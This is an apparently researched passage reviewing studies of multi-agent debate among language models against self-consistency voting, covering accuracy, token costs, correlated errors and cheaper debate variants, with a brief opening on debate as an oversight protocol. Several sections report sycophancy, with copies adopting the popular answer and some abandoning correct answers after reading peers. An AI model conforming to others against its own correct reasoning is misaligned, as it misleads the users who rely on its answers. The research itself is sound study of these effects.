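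Twenty of the 23 bits are only an address, like a page and line number. The other three correspond to a claim and the two premises it rests on, which in prose might be three sentences, so it doesn't follow that a person could settle a complicated dispute by reading 23 words. Sentences also rarely follow from two others by a fixed rule. In the dispute about the bridge, the judge could check A's shortened quotation in a moment, but the right verdict might still depend on another page. A judge checking a gate never has this problem, because the gate's output depends only on its two inputs.

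The theorem also assumes that Bob can find the faulty gate, however much computation this takes, but debaters fail to find the flaws in obfuscated arguments. It further assumes that both debaters know the judge's decision rule, which nobody can write down for a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, opaque judges and questions of human judgement as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models need so few look-ups.

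Writing out the gate values would also cost money. If each value took one token, Alice's million values would cost $40 at Fable 5.2's output price and take more than four and a half hours to write at 60 tokens per second. Bob's reading them would cost another $8. This would be pointless for a circuit, because an ordinary computer can evaluate a million gates in a fraction of a second. It might be worthwhile for a long argument whose steps only a person can assess, if it saved an expert paid $60 an hour more than 48 minutes.

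## Does a group of debating models beat a single model given the same budget?

A group of debating models usually does not beat a single model given the same budget. If the single model answers as many times as the debaters do and its most common answer is used, it is generally about as accurate as the debate or slightly more accurate, and it uses fewer tokens. Debate often beats one answer from one model, but so does taking the most common of several answers. A July 2026 study found a small advantage for debate, which could be due to chance.

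### The comparison the early studies left out

Multi-agent debate became popular because early experiments showed large gains. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, Du and colleagues (2023) raised accuracy from 67% to 82% on arithmetic and from 77% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liang and colleagues (2023) raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles, where a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time.

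These gains come from comparing debate with a single answer, although three copies debating for two rounds write six answers. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, note that Huang and colleagues later compared debate with self-consistency on GSM8K, using the same number of answers for each, and found no advantage for debate.

Whether debate beats even a single answer from one model depends on how researchers prompt that model. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Each method could make about six calls to the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a plain request for the answer in 34 of 45 cases, which agrees with the early results.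 But most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers told the single model to think step by step (chain of thought). On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a plain request, 74.7% with Du's form of debate, 80.7% with one chain of thought and 82.1% with self-consistency.

Across all four models, the five methods were significantly better than a single chain of thought in 16 of 180 comparisons and significantly worse in 91. One exception was MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, where two of the debate methods scored 75.4% and 75.9% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly ahead of self-consistency at 74.0%.

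### Why voting helps, and where it stops helping

Voting among answers works the same way as voting among judges. If five independent answers to a yes-or-no question are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and no model has to read anything another has written.

But answers from one model are far from independent. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) measured the correlation between errors for five small open models and found values from about 0.35 to 0.8, depending on the model and task. By the earlier jury formula, even an unlimited number of answers is then worth only 1.25 to 2.9 independent votes. This is why self-consistency levels off after a modest number of samples.

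The correct answer also needs only more votes than any other, which can be less than half. Nguyen and colleagues write its margin as

δ = β − (1 − β)*c*,

where β is the chance that one answer is right and *c* is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular mistake. If a model is right 40% of the time and half its errors agree, the correct answer gets 40% of the votes on average and the leading mistake gets 30%. More votes then help. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the leading mistake gets 35%, and more votes make the result worse.

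### Why reading other answers may change nothing

Debate also ends in a vote, so the exchange between models has to improve on voting alone. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li prove that under a simple model of debate, the exchange adds nothing on average.

Their model works much like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose three copies each have an urn with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball, announces the answer and puts the ball back. Every copy then adds one ball for each of the three announced answers, so each urn now holds 13. On average, 1.8 of the three new balls are for the correct answer, so its average share stays at 60% (7.8 out of 13). In a single debate, that share can rise to 69% if all three copies announce the correct answer or fall to 46% if all three are wrong.

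If *p*ₜ is a copy's chance of answering correctly after round *t*, the theorem says that

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *p*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Further rounds can make the copies more certain, but the chance that those rounds strengthen a mistake is in line with how often the mistake occurs. In the urn example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.6% after it, because the copies then share the same evidence and are wrong together slightly more often.

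The theorem assumes that the copies start with the same beliefs and that each one responds only to how many others gave an answer, not to their reasons. A useful debate has to break the second assumption: a correct argument must persuade more copies than an equally popular wrong one. That is plausible in mathematics, where a model may recognise a valid step that it failed to find. New information from outside the debate would also help. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 85.6% on a set of programming problems, against 78.1% for a single chain of thought, but that method also runs the programs and reads the results.

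Nguyen and colleagues tested the assumption by letting a model revise its answer with or without reading another copy's answer. Reading the other answer raised the accuracy of Falcon3-7B by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B by 2.0 and 3.8 points. The average effect is close to zero, as the theorem predicts, but the effect seems to depend on the model.

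In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, models switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 7.6% of cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. For ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat up to five. So the theorem does not strictly hold for real models, but debate still has to raise accuracy by more than spending the same budget on extra independent answers would.

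### Equal numbers of answers

In the broadest test of this kind, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate did not beat a single model given the same budget. They compared three-round debates with a vote among nine independent answers, using 23 models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The models' average scores across arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and a set of commonsense questions were 80.4% with one answer, 84.4% with debate and 84.8% with voting. The difference between debate and voting was significant only on the commonsense questions, where voting led by 2.3 points.

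An early version of the comparison put debate 1.8 points behind. Most of that gap arose because some transcripts exceeded the context window. When the researchers reran those debates with more room, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. Other studies may have underrated debate for the same reason.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested larger groups on harder questions. Ten copies of one model answered each question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising, whereas in the comparison, which they call self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both methods produced 30 answers per question, but debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, according to their detailed figures (the lower end is 2.1 in their abstract).

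One test was GSM-Hard, which puts larger and stranger numbers into school mathematics problems. The other, MMLU-Hard, combined exam questions from five difficult subjects. The table gives accuracy after the last round, both for the average copy and for the vote:

| Model and task | Average copy, self-correction | Average copy, debate | Vote, self-correction | Vote, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 54.0% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
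| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 37.3% | 14.4% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 32.2% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 62.2% | 59.9% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 63.5% | 59.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 42.4% | 43.8% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate did worse than voting in all six cases, though the two differences for Llama are not statistically significant. A single copy of Qwen allowed to write more did as well as the ten self-correcting copies on MMLU-Hard (66.7%). It used 619 tokens per question, compared with 17,401 for the debate.

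### How debate makes answers worse

In three of the six rows, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the vote was less accurate. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, voting added 7 points to the average copy's accuracy after self-correction but less than 3 after debate. Copies agree more once they have read one another's answers. Debate has therefore already achieved much of the gain a vote would have provided, and the copies share the mistakes that remain, so a vote can't correct them.

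Agreement among the Qwen copies on GSM-Hard rose from 58% in the first round to 84% after debate, and to 73% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the rise during debate to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others that developers may unintentionally train into models. They report that copies adopted the previous round's most popular answer up to 85.5% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a popular answer is often right. It also comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87% of the copies agreed before reading each other's answers.

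Some models abandon correct answers during debate. On GSM-Hard, a copy of Ministral that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses. In 56 of the 100 attempts where Ministral's self-correcting group succeeded and its debating group failed, most of the debaters had been right in the first round, so a vote before the debate would have given the correct answer.

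A control experiment suggests that the content of the other answers did little to help Qwen. When its copies read solutions to unrelated problems instead, their vote on GSM-Hard was right 63.2% of the time, which was better than after debate. The unrelated solutions can't have contained the answer, though they may have prompted the copies to use helpful methods.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also stress that in up to 32% of cases, the group got the answer wrong even though at least one copy had it right. This is weaker evidence against debate, because the same failure can be more common when copies don't communicate. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the figure was 24% after debate and 42% after self-correction, where the copies never communicated. A right answer can also appear by chance. With four options, ten copies guessing at random would include the right one 94% of the time.

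### One long chain of reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they answer, so a developer could instead use the debate's budget for one longer chain of thought. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two at equal limits on thinking tokens, not counting prompts or final answers. The questions require a model to combine several facts, such as an author's identity, the author's birthplace, and that town's mayor. The models tested were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

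In the debates, two copies of a model answered, criticised each other's answers and passed the results to a model that wrote the final answer. With 1,000 thinking tokens in total, debate scored 38.8% on average and a single chain of reasoning scored 41.8%. With 10,000 tokens, debate scored 42.0% and the single chain 42.6%. Debate scored higher with 100 tokens (37.0% against 29.0%), but 100 tokens are too few for either method to reason usefully.

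Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. If *C* is everything a single model knows about a question and *M* is a message written from it, then *M* can't contain more information about the correct answer *Y* than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

An ideal reader of *C* would therefore never need the message. But a real model may miss an implication that another copy has spelled out, so the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from debate. It also predicts that splitting up the work may help when a model uses its context badly. In a test with Qwen3-30B, the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones. A sequence of models, each handling one step, then did better than a single chain. They did not run this test on debate.

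The token limits were maximums, and single models often used far fewer tokens. For small models without special training in reasoning, a long chain of reasoning may not be a real alternative to debate. Nguyen and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B up to 8,192 tokens, but their solutions on GSM8K ended after about 275. Debating groups beat those single chains by 4.9 and 9.9 points. Self-consistency also beat the single chains, so the advantage came from having several attempts.

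### Reading leaves less room to think

Nguyen and colleagues work out what happens if reading and thinking share one fixed allowance of tokens. In a group of *n* models, each has a window of *W* tokens, reads a question of *q* tokens and *n* − 1 messages of *m* tokens, and loses *c* tokens to fixed instructions. The room left to think is

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*.

In a 2,000-token window, a 200-token question and 100 tokens of instructions leave 1,700 tokens. Each debater must also read a 320-token message from every other debater, which leaves each one 1,380 tokens in a group of two, 420 in a group of five and only 100 in a group of six. When measured on GSM8K, half of the solutions these models could find needed more than about 250 tokens. A sixth debater would therefore leave no member enough room for those solutions, and the group would do much worse. Under self-consistency,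 the copies don't read each other's messages, so each keeps 1,700 tokens however many there are.

The same accounting gives a condition for debate to win. Let *h* be the room without any messages to read, *p* the accuracy a model could reach with unlimited room, and φ the fraction of *p* that it reaches with a given amount. If reading the others raises *p* by *d*, debate can beat the vote only when

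*d* φ(*g*) > *p* (φ(*h*) − φ(*g*)).

Suppose the model's potential accuracy *p* is 80%, and the model reaches 95% of *p* (76%) with full room but 85% of *p* (68%) after making space for the messages. Reading the messages then lowers accuracy by 8 points, so they must raise *p* by more than 9.4 points to make up for it. The largest such increase they measured was 4.1 points, for Falcon on MMLU-Pro.

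Experiments tested the theory in 980 settings, combining five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four tasks, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and seven group sizes. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. It was significantly better in 57%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%.

The 93% depends heavily on small context windows and groups too large for them. Averaged over every setting, debate scored 55.0% and self-consistency 69.3%. With the best group size for debate at each window, the scores were 67.8% and 69.4%. When Qwen2.5-7B had between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens for GSM8K problems, both methods scored about 94%. A large current model with a million-token window is much closer to this last case, where communication barely reduces the tokens left for reasoning but doesn't improve accuracy either.

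### A result in favour of debate

Wunderlich and colleagues instead found that debate scored higher than self-consistency. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with many different numbers of copies and rounds. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%. Self-consistency scored at most 68.7%, with ten answers, and debate scored at most 70.0%, with four copies and two rounds.

A third method, mixture-of-agents, did better still, scoring 71.4%. Several copies of the model answer, further copies combine those answers into new ones, and a last copy writes the result. Unlike debaters, the copies don't accumulate a transcript. The score suggests that reading other answers can help if the model's task is to combine them.

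Debate leads by 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also picked the best of about a dozen settings for debate but only a handful for self-consistency, which gave debate more chances to score well by luck. They point out that the pattern persists across similar settings, so the lead may be real, but their data do not establish it.

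They measure the budget in estimated running time, which also favours debate. By their formulas, writing one token takes as long as reading about twelve. With the message lengths used in the previous section, a debate of four copies over two rounds takes as long as about nine single answers, so ten was a fair number to compare it with. If every token counts equally, as in the theory by Nguyen and colleagues, the same debate uses as many tokens as nearly 18 single answers. The choice of measure can't fully explain debate's advantage, because self-consistency had stopped improving at about ten answers.

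| Study | Models | What the budget limits | Debate | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models | Number of answers | 84.4% | 84.8% (vote) |
| Tran and Kiela | Four models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10,000 thinking tokens | 42.0% | 42.6% (one chain) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five open models, up to 12 billion parameters | Tokens read and written by each copy | 67.8% | 69.4% (vote) |
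| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Estimated running time | 70.0% | 68.7% (vote) |

Harder questions leave more room for improvement. When Wunderlich and colleagues used 15 to 20 times the computation of a single answer, accuracy rose by 9.0 points on questions the model rarely got right and by 2.2 points on easy ones. However, these figures combine all the methods, so they don't show that debate in particular helps more on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, which both studies used, all five of the smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues tested did better with voting than with debate, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Wunderlich and colleagues' larger model may have been better at using what it read, but the small context windows in Nguyen and colleagues' study also limited debate.

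### The value of mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a natural remedy is to mix different models. Zhang and colleagues let each debater draw its model at random from a varied set, and this improved every debate method they tried. The debate itself may not have caused the improvement, since using different models would also make a vote more accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the size of that effect. If errors have a correlation of *a* within each of *k* models and *b* between models, an unlimited number of answers is worth

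*k* / (*a* + (*k* − 1)*b*)

independent votes. With *a* = 0.6, one model is worth 1.7 votes. Adding a second model raises this to 2.2 if *b* is 0.3, and to nothing more than 1.7 if *b* is also 0.6.

Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models to separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of debate. Each team debated for three rounds, and the same three models also gave nine independent answers for a vote. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Repeating the experiment with new problems gave almost the same difference. Teams of four different models did about equally well with either method.

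The mixed teams were better at correcting themselves than copies of one model. Debate overturned 64% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for the copies. Some teams of weak models also beat their best member by ten points or more, but in those cases voting gained more over the best member (16.4 points) than debate did (13.5 points).

The strength of a team's models mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%, with the other combinations in between. Wunderlich and colleagues found the same pattern in mixture-of-agents, where three large models scored 70.1% on their own and 67.5% with two small models added.

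A simpler way to vary a group is to give copies of one model different personalities, but this lowered accuracy in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions by 7.3 points compared with an ordinary debate. The most varied personas lowered accuracy less, but on average they still did worse than no personas. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers made no measurable difference.

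### How far the results apply to current models

None of these studies tested a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a leading model already answers nearly all GSM8K problems correctly, so debate could improve little. Tests of current models would need much harder questions.

Some of the findings probably don't carry over to other models. The severe losses in small context windows should be rare in models with room for a million tokens, and Ministral's tendency to drop correct answers was not typical of models its size. For models that reason at length in private, rereading adds little to the total computation, so comparing at equal numbers of answers also means comparing at roughly equal computation.

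Correlated errors are likely to remain a problem as models improve, because agreement makes a vote less useful at any level of ability. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a limited check on GSM-Hard with Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter version. The copies lost almost no correct answers during debate but reached 96.5% agreement. Their vote was right 58.6% of the time after debate, compared with 63.0% after self-correction.

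The most encouraging result for debate with a stronger model comes from Tran and Kiela's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder of their two question sets, debate scored 47.0% with 5,000 thinking tokens, compared with 41.9% for a single model and 43.4% when a judge chose among independent answers. Prompting the single model to analyse the question more thoroughly raised its score to 45.5%. The researchers do not count debate's lead over the single model as statistically significant, but it appeared at every budget from 500 tokens up. A larger test with several current models could settle whether stronger models gain more from reading one another's answers.

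Nearly all these tests also had short answers that a program could count, which voting requires. Ferreira and colleagues instead had models write biographies of computer scientists and checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims that could be checked, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 54.6% in a single biography and 64.6% across nine independent biographies pooled together. A user who wanted one finished biography would still need a way to combine the nine.

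## Can the cost be cut without losing the benefit?

Debates can use far fewer tokens, usually with accuracy equal to or even higher than that of a full debate. It is less clear whether these reduced debates are worth running, because few studies compare them with self-consistency using the same number of tokens. In the earlier example, three models debating for five rounds used as many tokens as 69 single answers. A method that saves 60% of those tokens still uses the equivalent of about 28 single answers.

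### Debating only the doubtful questions

Most questions don't need a debate. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, compared single answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash with the results of three-way debates on six sets of questions. Debate corrected a wrong answer on 5% to 19% of the questions and overturned a right one on 3% to 14%. On all the others it made no difference to whether the answer was right. Their system tries to hold only the useful debates:

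1. One model answers with step-by-step reasoning, argues for a different answer, then makes its choice and states its confidence in each side.
2. A program measures 41 features of the question and the reply, such as readability and the number of hedging words.
3. A small neural network turns these features and the stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1. A low score suggests an error that a debate could correct.
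4. If the score is below 0.7, the models debate. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The researchers trained the network on two sets of questions that they did not use for testing. The table gives accuracy and tokens per question for the three tests without images:

| Method | MedQA (medical exams) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6%, 653 | 86.8%, 764 | 71.3%, 618 |
| Self-consistency, five answers | 77.3%, 3,482 | 88.2%, 3,772 | 74.5%, 3,622 |
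| Debate on every question | 81.9%, 4,034 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 76.4%, 3,446 |
| iMAD | 82.0%, 1,300 | 89.2%, 1,010 | 84.8%, 1,025 |

iMAD did better than full debate on GSM8K because it skipped most of the harmful debates. Debating every problem overturned 14.0% of the answers from right to wrong. iMAD debated only 22% of the problems and lost 2.7% of the answers this way.

The paper's two headline figures come from different comparisons. The 92% saving in tokens is relative to GroupDebate, a method described below that uses many tokens, and the gain of 13.5 points is relative to a single answer.

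iMAD also beat self-consistency on all six tests, with 63% to 76% fewer tokens. That is the comparison that matters, but it may not have been fair. Self-consistency needs varied answers, and Fan and colleagues give a default temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0, with no separate value for self-consistency. At that setting, the five answers would be almost identical. Voting did add very little, between 0.1 and 3.2 points.

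Another way to find the doubtful questions is to ask two different models and see whether they agree. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. If the two agree, their answer is accepted. If not, they debate for up to three rounds, and each may change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning. If they still disagree, five more agents vote. Two of these answer from scratch, and three first read a summary of the debate.

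The system also stops debates that aren't moving towards agreement. In one problem, Suzy's phone is one year old, Ben's is twice as old as hers, and Brandon's is four times as old as Ben's. One model gave the age of Brandon's phone as 12 years and the other gave 8. Each then switched to the other's answer, so they still disagreed. The system ended the debate, and the five voters chose 8 by four votes to one.

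On MMLU, the first two models agreed at once on 80% of the questions and were right on 92% of those, which took 980 tokens each. The debates settled another 14% of the questions and the vote settled the rest. The 20% that went to debate took about 5,700 to 6,700 tokens each, and the system got just over 60% of them right.

Averaged over six tests, HCP-MAD scored 82.5% with 2,137 tokens per question. An ordinary debate among three copies of Qwen scored 79.0% with 6,111 tokens, and self-consistency with three Qwen answers scored 78.1% with 1,376. With as many tokens as HCP-MAD, self-consistency could have used four or five answers instead of three.

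A bigger problem with this comparison is that HCP-MAD used two different models. With copies of one model instead, its MMLU score fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, almost the same as Qwen's score with self-consistency (82.6%). A fairer test would compare the two-model version with a vote among answers from both models. Ferreira and colleagues found that votes among different models did slightly better than debates between them.

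HCP-MAD's tests also cast doubt on iMAD's largest gain, 13.5 points on GSM8K. With a single chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 95.6% of the problems in the HCP-MAD tests but 71.3% in the iMAD tests. iMAD's gain was therefore measured from a baseline far below what the model can do without a debate. The iMAD tests limited replies to 512 tokens, a quarter of what HCP-MAD allowed, which may explain some of the difference.

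### Reading fewer of the other answers

The models can also debate every question but read less of what the others write. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) arranged six copies of GPT-3.5 in a ring, so that each read answers from its two neighbours instead of from all five others. This cut input tokens by 42% on algebra problems and by 44% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.0% on algebra and stayed at 84.5% on GSM8K. Each test had only 100 questions, so the gain on algebra is two questions.

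A small experiment suggests why reading less did no harm. The researchers gave a model different mixes of right and wrong answers to three GSM8K problems. Reading more answers helped the model when most were right but misled it when most were wrong. The ring also took longer to agree, which gave a correct minority more time to persuade the others.

Li and colleagues also had models judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. RLAIF uses judgements like these as rewards. For helpfulness, Mistral 7B's judgements matched people's 66.6% of the time in a ring, 65.5% in a full debate and 62.6% with self-consistency. The ring used 54% fewer input tokens than the full debate, but they don't report how many tokens self-consistency used.

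Liu and colleagues' method, GroupDebate, splits the models into small groups. Each group debates for two rounds, a model summarises the result, and every group reads the summaries before it debates again. With six copies of GPT-3.5 and four rounds, this cut tokens on GSM8K from 27,600 to 15,800 and raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. On MMLU it halved the tokens and raised accuracy from 64% to 80%, a jump the researchers do not explain. They acknowledge that the method still uses more tokens than single-model methods such as chain of thought.

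Later results were less favourable to GroupDebate. In the iMAD experiments, it used 2.6 to 4.8 times as many tokens as self-consistency with five answers and was less accurate on three of the six tests.

Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026), in *SVR-MAD*, let the debate itself determine who reads what. Six copies of a model answer the question. The system picks the copy that looks most reliable, at first from signals such as its confidence, and shows it the answers of copies that disagree, each in a separate debate. It then calculates a survival rate,

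(*r* − *c*) / *D*,

where *r* is the number of times the copy kept its answer, *c* the number of times it changed it, and *D* the number of debates. A copy that holds out twice and gives way once scores 0.33. If a copy holds out against every one of two or three challengers, the system accepts its answer and stops. Otherwise it turns to whichever copy now has the highest score, and if no answer survives within the budget, the copies vote.

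On hard questions, the survival rate is a better guide than confidence to which copy is right. When only one of the six copies had started with the right answer, the copy with the best survival rate was right 47% to 49% of the time, compared with 5% to 34% for the copies that ranked highest on confidence and similar signals.

The table compares SVR-MAD with self-consistency and with S²-MAD, an earlier method that removes links between models that already agree. It gives accuracy and tokens per question on olympiad mathematics and on HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions:

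| Model and test | Self-consistency, six answers | S²-MAD | SVR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad | 36.7%, 45,400 | 42.1%, 131,400 | 42.8%, 82,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 13.9%, 14,100 | 21.0%, 67,700 | 21.4%, 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad | 31.8%, 20,200 | 36.8%, 154,700 | 41.5%, 91,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 14.1%, 9,800 | 16.7%, 71,700 | 16.7%, 30,300 |

SVR-MAD used 38% to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival form of debate in each row. It also beat self-consistency by 2.6 to 9.7 points, which is some of the best evidence that an exchange between models can improve on a vote. But it used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens as self-consistency. With that many tokens, self-consistency could have used 11 to 27 answers instead of six.

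Extra answers may not have closed the gap, because the most popular answer to questions this hard is often wrong. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether they would. They also left out questions on which all six copies agreed from the start. Every method gives the same answer to those, so the gain over the full set of questions would be smaller.

### Shortening the messages

Word limits are the simplest way to shorten a debate. In the example with three models and five rounds, cutting each message from 300 tokens to 150 lowers the total from 34,500 tokens to 18,750. Limits can also matter for training, since the debate training by Kenton and colleagues failed without one. However, they don't reduce private reasoning, which makes up most of the bill for some models.

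Summaries shorten the transcript after the models have written it. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, debates with summaries were also slightly more accurate than full-text debates, for all four models on all three sets of questions. But the full-text debates were at a disadvantage, because the transcript outgrew the context window by the fifth round and the researchers had to truncate it.

Dropping the earlier rounds also seems to do little harm. HCP-MAD and GroupDebate pass on only the latest replies or summaries, and both did better than ordinary debate. But they changed other things too, so this is weak evidence.

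Wu and colleagues' method, DebateOCR, renders the transcript of the debate so far as an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Two existing vision models convert the image into 256 units, and a small trained network translates these into a form that the debating model can read in place of text. The transcript then takes up 256 tokens, however long the debate has been.

With three models and five rounds on GSM8K, this method cut input tokens from 59,200 to 4,500. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the time per problem fell from 131 seconds to 58. Accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 77.6% for the full text and 80.2% for summaries.

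There are reasons to be cautious about these results. By a rough calculation, an image of that size holds 3,000 to 4,000 tokens of text in 12-pixel type, but the transcript would be about 7,900 tokens by the fifth round, so some of it must be missing or too small to read. The paper also reports accuracy on the MATH problems as 46.8% in two places and 76.3% in a third, for what appears to be the same set-up. Because the method feeds its units directly into the model, it needs access that providers of commercial models don't normally give.

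Methods that cut only the cost of reading also have a limited effect on the total cost. In the example with three models and five rounds, the writing alone costs 18 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, while 15 independent answers cost 20.4 cents in total. Even if compression made reading free, the debate would cost about as much as the 15 independent answers, and it would still have to be more accurate than a vote among them. Wu and colleagues did not compare DebateOCR with this kind of vote, known as self-consistency.

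### Stopping sooner

Fewer rounds save on both reading and writing, and most studies suggest that little would be lost:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect of going on longer |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds about hidden stories | Model judges did best after one or two |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | One round or three | No significant difference |
| Elasky and colleagues | One critique, with or without rebuttals | No measurable difference |
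| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | A rebuttal during training | Helped a weakened judge but not the normal one |
| Ferreira and colleagues | One to five rounds in mixed teams | A gain of 2.6 points in round two, then none |
| Liu and colleagues (GroupDebate) | Number of rounds | Accuracy rose up to round four, then fell |
| Liu and colleagues (HCP-MAD) | A limit of two, four or six rounds | MMLU: 86.0%, 86.3%, 86.3%. Graduate science: 55.1%, 54.0%, 50.0% |
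| Wu and colleagues | One to eight rounds on GSM8K | Three copies rose from 74.5% to at least 81.5% |

The last row is the clearest evidence for long debates, but more votes alone would have provided a good part of the gain. Three copies write 24 answers over eight rounds, and only three of those are available for the first-round vote. Eight copies scored 78.8% in the first round, before reading each other's answers.

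If the token budget allows a larger debate, adding another model is usually better than adding another round. GroupDebate tested ordinary debate, starting with four copies of GPT-3.5 and three rounds. On GSM8K, adding a fourth round raised accuracy from 84% to 86% and brought the total to 16,300 tokens. Adding a fifth copy instead also gave 86%, but used 13,700 tokens. On the other three tests, the extra copy again did at least as well as the extra round and used fewer tokens.

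The shortest judged debate ends after one critique. Suppose again that the question is 200 tokens long and that each message and the verdict take 300. An answer, a critique and a verdict then use 2,400 tokens. If the proposer and the critic each add a rebuttal, the total is 5,500, so leaving out the rebuttals saves 56% and shortens the wait from five steps to three. The rebuttals would mainly be worth keeping if the judge were too weak to assess the critique without them.

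A debate can end when it gets stuck instead of running for a fixed number of rounds. Switching off the rule that does this in HCP-MAD raised tokens per question on MMLU from 1,977 to 2,753, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Debating only during training

A developer can also confine debate to training, so that users pay for a single answer. The DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues works this way, since the trained model needs neither critic nor judge. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, apply the idea to multi-agent debate:

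1. Several models, three in the main tests, debate each training question. Each has to look for errors in its own reasoning and criticise two of the others. If it changes its answer, it must give a reasoning step that nobody has used yet.
2. The answer they agree on, or the majority's answer, counts as correct, so the method needs no answer key.
3. A single model answers the question eight times. It earns 2 points for matching the group's answer and up to 1 more for format and brevity. Training then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely.

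"Debate, Train, Evolve" trained six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on debates, so that each could then answer alone. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the trained models scored 8.9 points higher than the originals on average, and 2.4 points higher than three-model debates. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6% alone, 60.8% in a debate, and 66.2% alone after training. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4 points on GSM8K after training, and a second cycle of debate and training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

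The main results compare the trained model with the original and with debate, but not with self-consistency. A comparison with a model trained on majority votes among independent answers would be even more useful, because these take less computation to collect than debates. Training on all the questions beat training only on the debated ones by 4.4 points on average, which suggests that debate may not be essential. The models therefore also learned from questions on which all the models had agreed from the start, though the larger number of examples may explain the difference.

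How much training saves depends on how many questions the model later answers. If training costs *F* tokens, a debate costs *d* and a single answer costs *s*, then over *N* questions each answer costs *s* + *F*/*N*. Training is cheaper than debating every question once

*N* > *F* / (*d* − *s*).

Srivastava and colleagues estimate that one pass through the training data takes 8,000 debates and about 2 million tokens. That is 250 tokens per debate, so it probably leaves out most of what the models read and wrote while debating. With the message lengths used above, a debate between three models over two rounds takes 5,700 tokens, and a single answer takes 500. The 8,000 debates would therefore use 45.6 million tokens, and eight practice answers per question would add 32 million, making *F* about 78 million.

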